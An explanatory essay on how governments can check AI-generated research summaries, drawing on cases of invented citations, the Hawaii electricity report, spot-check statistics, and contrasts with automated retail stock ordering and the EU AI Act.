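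A month after that apology, The Independent, a Canadian news outlet, found similar faults in a Deloitte report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* showed that the C$1.6 million plan for staffing the health service cited papers that don't exist. The reporters initially inferred AI use from the false citations. According to CTV News, one invented paper supposedly examined whether recruiting health workers locally is worth the cost, and Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte drew on made-up papers in its cost-effectiveness analyses. The false citations were therefore more serious than formatting errors, because they bore on how the province should spend its money.

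The provincial government promised to review its use of AI. Nine months later, Brake (2026) reported in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI* that a watchdog couldn't look into the matter and that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to the original story.

Deloitte stood by its recommendations in both countries, and The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* quotes it as standing by them "firmly". The recommendations may well be sound. But if a report loses several of its sources and no recommendation changes, either the sources never mattered or nobody checked whether they did. If they never mattered, readers still don't know what the recommendations are based on.

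The known cases also include reports from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and a draft AI policy that South Africa withdrew in April 2026. These cases can't show how often checking fails, because false references go unreported when officials delete them before publication or when no outsider looks them up.

### The Hawaii electricity report

False statements about real studies are harder to catch than invented papers, as an economist in Hawaii discovered in July 2026.

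Michael Roberts and a doctoral student, Ethan Hartley, published a report through the University of Hawaiʻi's economic research organisation, UHERO. They concluded that the island of Oʻahu needed no new power plants and that solar energy would be cheaper. The state's governor, who supported a proposed gas plant, called the report "baloney". The utility Hawaiian Electric, which wanted to upgrade one of its own power plants, found that Roberts had mistakenly used the 2018 price for power from large solar farms, 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The current price was 21 to 23 cents, according to Civil Beat (2026).

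Roberts corrected this quickly but introduced a worse mistake, writing that contract prices on the US mainland for solar power with battery storage had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024, when they had doubled. An AI assistant had wrongly summarised a real study from Berkeley Lab, and he hadn't checked the summary. "It looked right to me," he told a reporter for Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026).

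A checker who searched for the Berkeley study's title would have found it and been reassured. Catching the error required opening the study and reading the prices. The false trend also supported the report's argument for solar power, which may be why it looked right. Roberts then checked the whole report and found more errors, including one that overstated the cost of the gas project. He withdrew the report on 7 July, and the University of Hawaiʻi's *Faculty author temporarily withdraws UHERO report on Hawaiʻi's electricity future* (2026) announced a review of UHERO's publication standards. Roberts still expects solar to be the cheapest option.

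A correction introduced the mistake, as happened with some of the bad references in the MAHA report. People tend to check a report before publication and then correct it in a hurry, so the corrections may get the least scrutiny.

Hawaii's energy debate also included a more traditional mistake that year. The state energy office acknowledged miscalculating how much customers would save if gas replaced oil. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *State Energy Office acknowledges cost-savings miscalculation in natural gas study* (2026) reports that an independent expert, Matthias Fripp, was the first to suspect a spreadsheet error. Both studies had critics with the knowledge and motivation to examine the figures. A confidential briefing for a minister has few such readers, so its authors can't count on outsiders to find errors they missed.

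### How people check a machine's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It could easily affect reviewers, because a fluent draft with references looks much like one that somebody has already verified.

In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built CoSLR, a system that helps researchers write literature reviews. It stops at three points, where the user must approve the search strategy, select the papers and approve the final report. The researchers had 63 people, mostly students and researchers with a background in software engineering, try it for about 15 minutes and asked how far they would trust its drafts.

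The participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they trusted the system's summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two people (35%) gave a 4 or 5, 22 gave a 3, and 19 gave a 1 or 2. Those who expected the system to save more time tended to trust it more, but the association was fairly weak (a rank correlation of 0.30). About 70% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand.

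Islam and colleagues relied on self-reports rather than observed behavior, and someone who reports high trust may still check carefully. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three already required. The researchers didn't test whether CoSLR's summaries were accurate, so nobody can tell whether the third of participants who trusted them were wrong to do so. The study does show a weakness in the checkpoints, because each requires only a single confirmation. The system would therefore record the same approval whether a user had read every paper or none.

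Islam and colleagues suggest making the checks harder at the stages where a mistake would do the most damage. For example, the software could block a conclusion until the user had opened the cited study and confirmed a particular figure. They cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which features that forced people to think reduced over-reliance on AI, but people liked them less than easier designs. A department that chose its software by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with weak checks.

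Research by Bansal and colleagues shows that a more accurate AI system doesn't automatically make the team of person and machine more accurate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example of how this could happen, that a tool gets 10 claims in every 100 wrong and an alert official catches eight of them, leaving two. The next version gets only two in 100 wrong, but the official now rarely finds a mistake, grows careless and catches only one error in ten, which leaves 1.8. The tool makes a fifth as many errors, but the briefings have barely improved. Officials would probably also become more confident in the briefings.

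### How much a spot check can show

Most departments can't check everything, so they may check a random sample of claims. The arithmetic is the same as for a system's track record, where a ministry needed 59 faultless conclusions to be confident that the system was right at least 95% of the time. Suppose a share $p$ of the claims in a long report are wrong. If a checker finds no errors in $n$ randomly chosen claims, the department can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ for which:

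$$(1-p)^n<0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean checks.

In a shorter report, the checker needs to check fewer claims, but still a large share of them. If the report has 400 claims, the checker would have to check 211 and find no errors to show that fewer than 1% are wrong.

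The rule holds only if the checker recognises every error in the sample. If the checker catches a share $d$ of them, finding no errors shows only that $p$ is below about $3/(nd)$.

| Claims checked, no error found | Upper limit if the checker catches every error | Upper limit if the checker catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 60 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

A department seldom knows $d$, but could estimate it by planting false claims in a draft and counting how many the checker finds. It would need to plant several kinds of false claim, because a checker who only looks up titles will catch nearly every invented paper but miss every reversed price trend.

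Random sampling also treats all claims as equally important. If one false claim among 400 overturns the conclusion, a checker who samples 100 has a 25% chance of finding it. An error rate of 0.25% would be excellent for most purposes, but here the single error changes the conclusion. It makes more sense to check every claim that would change the recommendation if it were false, and to sample the rest. In the Hawaii report, those claims would have included the prices of solar power and gas.

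Checkers can catch invented references by looking up every footnote instead of a sample. The first version of the MAHA report had 522 footnotes, and NOTUS counted seven invented sources. If that count is right, a checker who looked up 50 footnotes at random would have had only about an even chance of finding any of them. Looking up all 522 at two minutes each would have taken about 17 hours, and software could have done most of the work much faster.

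Spot checks are least useful for finding missing studies, because checking a sample of the report's sentences can't reveal a study the report leaves out. A reviewer would have to sample the rejected records, and eligible studies are rare among them. Suppose a tool rejects 8,000 records, and a reviewer rereads 300 without finding a mistake. The tool has probably wrongly rejected fewer than 1%, but that could still be nearly 80 studies, and the truancy review included only 28. To be 95% sure that fewer than three eligible studies were missing, the reviewer would have to reread about 5,050 of the 8,000 without finding a mistake.

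Reviewers can do better if the tool scores each record for relevance, because they can start with the rejected records that came closest to inclusion. This works only if the scores are accurate. A tool that misinterprets the question may give relevant records its lowest scores.

### Checking AutoSynthesis step by step

When a system records its steps, people can look for mistakes at the stage where they arise. AutoSynthesis is a useful example because its developers could compare its main result, on whether AI-written messages are more persuasive than human-written ones, with an expert meta-analysis.

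AutoSynthesis first maps a paper's experiments, listing the groups, the outcomes and the section that reports each result, and only then extracts the figures for the relevant outcomes. This should prevent some mix-ups when a paper contains several experiments. Another component checks each number against the article and can correct a wrong value if it finds the right one. GPT-5.4 mini does both the extraction and the check, so it could misread a table the same way twice. The check is more likely to catch a number that appears nowhere in the article.

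The complete run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50. According to Taherinezhad and colleagues, the system included five of the experts' seven studies. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it couldn't get the full text of the other. It also included three studies that the experts hadn't. One had come out after the experts' search, and another was on a website they hadn't searched. Including the third was a mistake, because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them.

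| | Expert meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 7 | 8 |
| Effect sizes combined | 12 | 20 |
| Average effect (Hedges' *g*) | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues describe this as close agreement because the two averages differ by only 0.123. They borrow a tolerance of 0.20 from research on how far reanalyses of the same data differ. That tolerance is too generous here because, around the experts' estimate of 0.020, it would accept anything from −0.18 to 0.22. Findings that AI is somewhat less persuasive or somewhat more persuasive would both count as agreement. The experts found no clear difference between AI and human messages, while AutoSynthesis found a statistically significant advantage for AI. A regulator deciding whether to restrict AI-written political advertising could reasonably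 act on one result and not on the other.

AutoSynthesis had newer evidence, so the experts aren't necessarily right. But no single study explains the gap. When the developers removed the studies one at a time, the average stayed between about 0.13 and 0.16, so deleting the study included by mistake would not have brought it near 0.020. Retrieval, which the developers blame for most of the differences, can't be the whole explanation, because even for the seven effect sizes that appeared in both analyses, the values only partly matched (a correlation of 0.69).

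The expert review's lead author, who also worked on AutoSynthesis, could use the log to examine the disputed studies and judge which differences were mistakes. But this person already had a finished expert review to compare with the log, whereas a ministry would mainly use such a system when it had none.

Without one, an official could still read the eight included papers and would have a good chance of noticing the one about preferences. The official could also read the 17 papers the system retained after its first screening but left out of the calculation. Reading all 25 papers at two hours each would take about 50 hours. The official would need to run a separate search to find the study the system's search had missed. Raising the developers' limit of 40 papers per database would make the review more complete, but checking it would take longer.

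### When full checking costs as much as the review

Taherinezhad and colleagues cite estimates that a systematic review often takes more than 1,000 hours of work. If checking a machine's version took as long, a government would gain little from the machine. How much time the machine saves depends on the task, because some answers are much quicker to check than to produce.

The table below gives invented times for a review about the size of the truancy review. The times are for one person either doing each task by hand or checking everything the machine did, and they exclude the protocol and the search.

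| Task | Hours by hand | Hours to check in full |
|---|---|---|
| Screen 8,000 titles and abstracts | 67 | 67 |
| Judge 700 full documents | 117 | 58 |
| Extract data from 28 studies | 84 | 28 |
| Calculate the average effect | 20 | 1 |
| Appraise the studies and write the conclusion | 80 | 60 |
| Total | 368 | 214 |

Rerunning the code to check a calculation takes almost no time, and checking an extracted number is fairly quick if the log gives the page. But checking whether the machine wrongly rejected an abstract means reading the abstract and making the decision again, which is as much work as screening it in the first place. Nobody can tell whether a conclusion is stated too confidently without knowing the studies behind it.

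In this example, full checking takes 58% of the time needed to do the work by hand. To also find results that the machine had failed to extract, the checker would have to read all 28 studies closely. Checking the extraction would then take 84 hours, as long as extracting the data by hand, and the total would rise to 270 hours, or 73% of the time needed by hand. A badly documented machine summary could easily take longer to check than a new review would take to produce, because the checker would first have to reconstruct how the tool reached each claim.

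The extra hours can make the result better than a review by one person. Suppose a machine misses 3% of the eligible studies and a person screening alone misses 13%. If their mistakes are independent and the team keeps every record that either selected, together they miss about 0.4%. This works only if the person decides before seeing the machine's decision. A person who sees "exclude" next to an abstract may simply agree, and the team then misses nearly as many studies as the machine would alone. Software could hide the machine's decision until the reviewer had entered their own, which would add no reading time.

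Even 214 hours is more than five weeks' work for one person, and a minister may want the answer tomorrow. In a day, an official could use software to confirm that every cited source exists, read the few studies that support the main conclusion, and search for studies that contradict it. The official would not have checked the rejected records or most of the extracted data, and should tell the minister so in the briefing.

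## Why stock ordering is easier to hand over than public policy

A shop can let a program decide how many pies to order without anyone checking its reasoning. If the orders are bad, the shop throws pies away or disappoints customers, and the manager usually notices within weeks. A ministry that acts on a bad summary of the research may not find out for years, and other people suffer for the mistake. These differences largely explain why opacity is a bigger problem in government than in business, although there are exceptions in both.

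### How many pies to order

Operations researchers call this kind of stock ordering the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a shop buys pies for £4, sells them for £10 and gets £1 for each one left over. The shop loses £6 in profit for each pie it is short ($C_u$) and £3 for each pie left over ($C_o$).

The shop should keep adding pies to the order as long as the next one can be expected to earn more than it loses. That pie earns £6 if demand exceeds the rest of the order and loses £3 if it doesn't. The gain and loss balance at the order $Q$ for which the probability that demand $D$ is no higher than $Q$ is:

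$$P(D\le Q)=\frac{C_u}{C_u+C_o}=\frac{6}{6+3}\approx 0.667$$

The shop should therefore order enough to meet demand on two days out of three. If daily demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best order is:

$$Q=100+0.431\times 20\approx 109$$

The fraction has the same form as the threshold for approving a food additive. Setting that threshold took a value judgement about how bad each mistake would be, whereas the shop can take both costs from its accounts.

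Even the best order loses about £65 a day compared with an order placed knowing demand in advance. The table shows what happens if the program gets average demand wrong by 10% and nobody corrects the error.

| Forecast of average demand | Order | Days sold out | Average sales | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (too low) | 99 | 53% | 91 | £74 |
| 100 (correct) | 109 | 33% | 96 | £65 |
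| 110 (too high) | 119 | 18% | 98 | £73 |

A forecast that is 10% too high costs the shop about £7.50 a day, or 1.4% of its expected profit. If the forecast were right, the shop would sell about 106 pies a day, but it sells only 98. After about three weeks, that gap would be twice its standard error, which should make the manager suspicious. By then the error would have cost roughly £150, less than a third of one day's profit. A chain that made the same error on 100 such products could probably spot it after one day, if demand for each product varied independently.

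A forecast that is too low is harder to notice because the shop can't sell pies it doesn't have. With a forecast of 90, average sales are 91, so the forecast looks almost perfect. The manager would have to notice that the shop sells out on about half of all days instead of a third. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the same problem in real grocery data, where products were out of stock in about 10.6% of the weekly records. A program trained on the raw sales would underestimate what customers wanted. Fast feedback can therefore mislead a shop that doesn't record when its shelves were empty.

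### Why the shop doesn't need an explanation

The manager doesn't need to know how the program made its forecast, because the sales record shows whether the program is reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this kind of evidence in place of an explanation. The record also builds up quickly. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) notes that shops order stock item by item and day by day. A shop that orders daily gets 59 results in two months, while a ministry might wait almost 11 years for as many.

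Mistakes are also small, and the shop can easily correct them by changing the next day's pie order. The shop chose the program, keeps the savings, pays for most of the errors, and doesn't have to explain its orders to anyone. A customer who finds an empty shelf can usually buy something else.

Stock ordering is also easier to hand over because retailers largely agree on what good ordering is. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test for language models that manage stock, scores them on costs, how often stock runs out and how quickly it sells. A ministry and its critics, however, may disagree about whether to judge a school programme on attendance, exam results or pupils' happiness.

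Forecasters can test a program against what customers did. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of 24 methods on data from an online marketplace. For each of eight dates, three months apart, the researchers gave every method only the data available by then and compared its forecast with demand over the next six months. In SciConBench, by contrast, the only standard for comparison is expert reviews.

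### Automated ordering in practice

Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepStock* that since October 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba has let a neural network decide how much to reorder of everything the company itself sells on its shopping site Tmall. This covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million separate stock levels. The network learned by replaying past sales, using a form of trial and error called reinforcement learning.

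Alibaba introduced the system in stages. In July 2024 it tried the network on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the other 90%, these products ran out slightly less often, and the time stock spent in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days. But the company had picked products whose stock it was managing badly, and some of them would probably have improved anyway.

In April 2025 Alibaba extended the system to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. It then simulated what its old methods would have done that month. Compared with this simulation, the system had cut storage time by about one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no clear change in how often products ran out. The company had learned within a year that the gain was much smaller than the pilot suggested. It estimates that it saves 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs, or roughly 0.3% of the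 value of its stock, which is about 5 billion yuan.

The team included Alibaba staff, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. But Xie and colleagues report that a standard version of the network performed badly. In a test on past data, the share of days when products were out of stock was 10 percentage points higher than with the final version, and stock was kept about six days longer. The researchers fixed this by building in ideas from inventory theory. The network now sets a target stock level, partly by weighting past and forecast demand, and a simple formula subtracts what the company already has or has ordered. The changes improved the results and made the system easier to understand, because a manager can see whether a target looks sensible. Rudin would approve of that added clarity, though nobody can fully explain how the network chooses the weights.

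Simpler systems can also work well. Szabłowski won an ordering competition covering 599 combinations of shop and product, using a machine-learning forecast followed by a separate ordering rule. He points out that separating the two makes it easier to tell which needs improvement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested several kinds of forecast in a simulation based on real food sales. Machine-learning forecasts, especially those from neural networks, lowered costs while meeting more of the demand.

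The results for general-purpose language models are more mixed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested them on 1,320 ordering problems. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever having stock left over. A standard formula scored 0.445. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 on its own and 0.538 when it could see and overrule the formula's recommendation.

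Gemini did much better than the formula when deliveries were unreliable, because it could infer that an order had been lost. But when demand varied randomly around a steady average, it sometimes treated random changes as trends, and it scored 0.653 against the formula's 0.802. It also barely responded to costs. When changes in the profit margin raised the target fraction (0.667 in the pie example) from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods in which Gemini had stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%, while the formula's rose from 47% to 60%.

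That last failure would be more dangerous in a ministry. A shop would see the leftover stock, but a minister who read only "the additive is safe" couldn't tell that the model hadn't factored in the harm a wrong answer would cause.

Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people played an ordering game based on three real products. With advice from both the formula and the language model, they scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.482 for the same system without people. Human oversight improved the results, perhaps partly because players saw the outcome of each order before placing the next. An official who checks a research summary rarely gets such feedback. The researchers used small, fast models from late 2025, so current systems may need less human help.

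Older models made some of the same mistakes as people, who tend to order too few high-margin products and too many low-margin ones. In the pie example, a shop that ordered the average of 100 would lose about £72 a day instead of £65. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found that GPT-4 deviated from the best order by up to 70% more than people did, and that such biases persisted even when models had the correct formula. The more efficient GPT-4o did almost perfectly. Both models are long out of date, but the study shows how easy such mistakes are to measure when everybody agrees on the right answer.

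### Two years to learn whether a reform worked

England's Transforming Rehabilitation reform, one of the policies Gilbert criticises, illustrates the problem of slow feedback. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched the £3.7 billion reform, which split the probation service in two. The ministry made 21 private companies responsible for low- and medium-risk offenders and tied part of the companies' pay to results.

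Gilbert writes that reoffending figures take two years to arrive and can't be attributed to any one company. The ministry was trying to copy a commercial arrangement in which suppliers earn more by doing better, but it couldn't measure which companies had done better. It also introduced the reform without a pilot, and the reform was already two years old when Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in 2016 that the payment model couldn't work.

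Even when the figures came, they were mixed. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22% more offences each. An official who looked only at the first figure could have called the reform a modest success. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits, but according to Gilbert, it spent £467 million on ending the contracts early, and the public also bore the cost of the extra crime.

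Gilbert is a critic of the reform, her account of it is short, and no AI system was involved. But if the ministry had relied on an opaque machine synthesis in 2014, it would have had no early results to judge the machine by. The ministry would have needed to examine the reasoning beforehand, and probation staff could have told it that the payment model had a problem.

### The duty to give reasons

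A government may also have to explain a decision, whether or not it turns out well. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied this rule in August 2026, in a case about grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. According to its *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Congress reserved 75% of the grant money for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation had proved effective, and the other 25% for developing and testing new ideas.

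In June 2026 the health department published new conditions for both kinds of grant. Programmes had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which the department described as understanding how a healthy body works. The department admitted in its notice that the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy. It also cancelled 53 of 67 existing grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

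The department's notices cited seven articles on body literacy. A lawyer for the plaintiffs couldn't find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be invented, and the other three had titles similar to real articles in different journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) adds that some of the real articles didn't support the department's claims. For example, the department had made a claim about teenagers' sexual decisions, but the nearest real article was about infections among adults with several partners.

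Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he didn't find that the department had used AI, and his decision didn't depend on whether it had. Techdirt's headline, *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), overstates the ruling, since the court gave no such order.

The legal ground was the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts block federal agency actions that are "arbitrary and capricious". An agency's action must be "reasonable and reasonably explained". Cooper found that the new policy probably failed this test because its terms were vague, it conflicted with the evidence before the court, and the department hadn't acknowledged or justified its change in position. He would probably have reached the same result even if all seven citations had been real. In October 2025 another judge in the same court had struck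 down an earlier version of the policy, partly because the department gave no reasoned explanation for it.

Cooper's ruling is preliminary. It stops the department from applying the policy while the case continues, but it doesn't restore the cancelled grants, because Cooper was unsure whether his court had the power to do so. According to Education Week (2026), government lawyers called the lawsuit premature and told the court they couldn't fully argue the merits in an emergency hearing.

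The department's duty was to give reasons that a court could examine. Cooper wrote that it was free to form its own views on teenage pregnancy, and under the cases he cites, it didn't have to prove that its new policy was better than the old one. An agency could probably meet this duty after using AI to find studies, as long as the studies existed and the agency explained what it concluded from them. It would be much harder to defend a policy if the agency's only reason was that the system recommended it.

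At the hearing, a government lawyer offered a milder reading of the conditions, in which some programmes could leave out abstinence or body literacy. Cooper refused to rely on it, because courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted. A department that followed an opaque synthesis and asked a chatbot for a justification after somebody sued would face the same objection. It would need to record its reasons from the start, even if the synthesis method had been accurate in the past.

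The duty to give reasons doesn't cover everything a government does. Congress doesn't have to give reasons for its laws, and English law imposes no general duty to give them, although particular statutes and the need for fairness often create one. Some companies also have to give reasons. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

### Decisions that don't fit the labels

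A government's vaccine stockpile is inventory, so the newsvendor formula applies to it. Suppose each unused dose costs £10. Officials should buy enough to meet demand in 90% of outbreaks if they put the harm from each missing dose at £90, and in 99% if they put it at £990. They can't find the right figure in any accounts, and people who go without a vaccine can't get it elsewhere.

Experience won't help much either. Suppose the government wants enough stock for 99% of outbreaks, but a faulty forecast leads it to buy enough for only 90%. If an outbreak comes once every ten years, there is a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that the stock will never run short in the next 50 years, in which case officials would probably think the forecast was fine. Routine childhood vaccines are different, because clinics order them often and can predict demand from the number of births. A health ministry could reasonably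 let an opaque program handle those orders, with some extra stock for safety, but insist that the outbreak stockpile be based on a forecast it can examine.

An official's first scoping note is policy work, but mistakes in it can do little harm. Suppose the official asks a chatbot for ways to reduce truancy before commissioning a review. The reviewers will find out if the list includes a useless programme, but they may never look at the best one if the list leaves it out. The note is therefore low-risk only if the reviewers also search for options that aren't on the list. If the official treats the list as complete, the options it omits have already been ruled out.

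Some government decisions are even closer to ordering pies. A local authority could use AI to write text messages reminding parents about school attendance. It could send different versions to randomly chosen families, compare attendance after a month and drop any version that did badly. It wouldn't need to know why the AI chose its wording, although somebody should read the messages before they go out.

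Some business decisions, however, get slow feedback. Retailers also use forecasts to negotiate with suppliers, and *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* describes reviews based on 26 or 52 weeks of sales, with terms that commit money for the year ahead. A biased forecast could cost a retailer far more in these negotiations than in a daily order.

| Decision | When a mistake shows | How easily it can be undone | Who else pays | Are reasons owed? |
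|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily pie order | Within weeks | With the next order | Almost nobody | No |
| Yearly supplier terms | Within about a year | At the next review | Perhaps the supplier | Usually not |
| Text reminders to parents | After about a month | With the next message | Families, slightly | Sometimes |
| First scoping note | During the review, if reviewers search afresh | Easily, until the review ends | Nobody at first | Not yet |
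| Vaccine stockpile for outbreaks | In an outbreak, if at all | Hardly, once an outbreak starts | The public | Often |
| Probation reform | After two years or more | At great expense | The public | Often |

### Which differences matter most

The most important difference is probably how much harm a mistake can do before somebody notices and stops it. A rough estimate is:

$$\text{total loss}\approx \text{loss per day}\times(\text{days to notice}+\text{days to stop})+\text{cost of stopping}$$

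For the pie shop with the high forecast, this is about £7.50 a day for 22 days, or £165, and stopping costs nothing. In the probation reform, the ministry waited two years for its first figures and then paid £467 million to end the contracts. The formula is the same whether a company or a government makes the decision.

Governments can change some of these quantities. The Ministry of Justice could have tried its reform in a few areas first, as Alibaba did with 10% of its imported products, and negotiated contracts that were cheaper to end. It could also have tracked an earlier measure, such as missed probation appointments, though that might not predict reoffending well. With these changes, the ministry could have relied on an opaque synthesis with less risk, because it would soon see from the policy's results if the synthesis was wrong.

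A shop that accepts the risk of an opaque program is mostly risking its own money, while a ministry is risking the safety or schooling of people who didn't choose the program. Better feedback reduces the harm but doesn't give those people a say. Where the law requires reasons, a ministry would still need to explain its decision in terms that people could challenge, even if a pilot had shown that its system was excellent.

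### How the EU AI Act treats the two uses

The European Union's AI Act also regulates systems more by what they do than by who uses them. As adopted in 2024, it bans a few practices and sets strict rules for a list of high-risk uses by companies as well as governments. These uses include screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness, deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and serving as a safety component in the supply of water or electricity.

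Neither ordinary stock ordering nor summarising research for a minister is on the list of high-risk uses. A system that summarises the evidence for changing everybody's benefits generally doesn't count as high-risk, although one that decides a single family's benefits does. The list mostly covers decisions about individuals and physical danger, so it largely leaves out harm caused through policy.

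A separate transparency rule does cover some machine syntheses. Anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The rule doesn't cover confidential briefings, or published reports that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Act itself doesn't specify how thorough that review must be.
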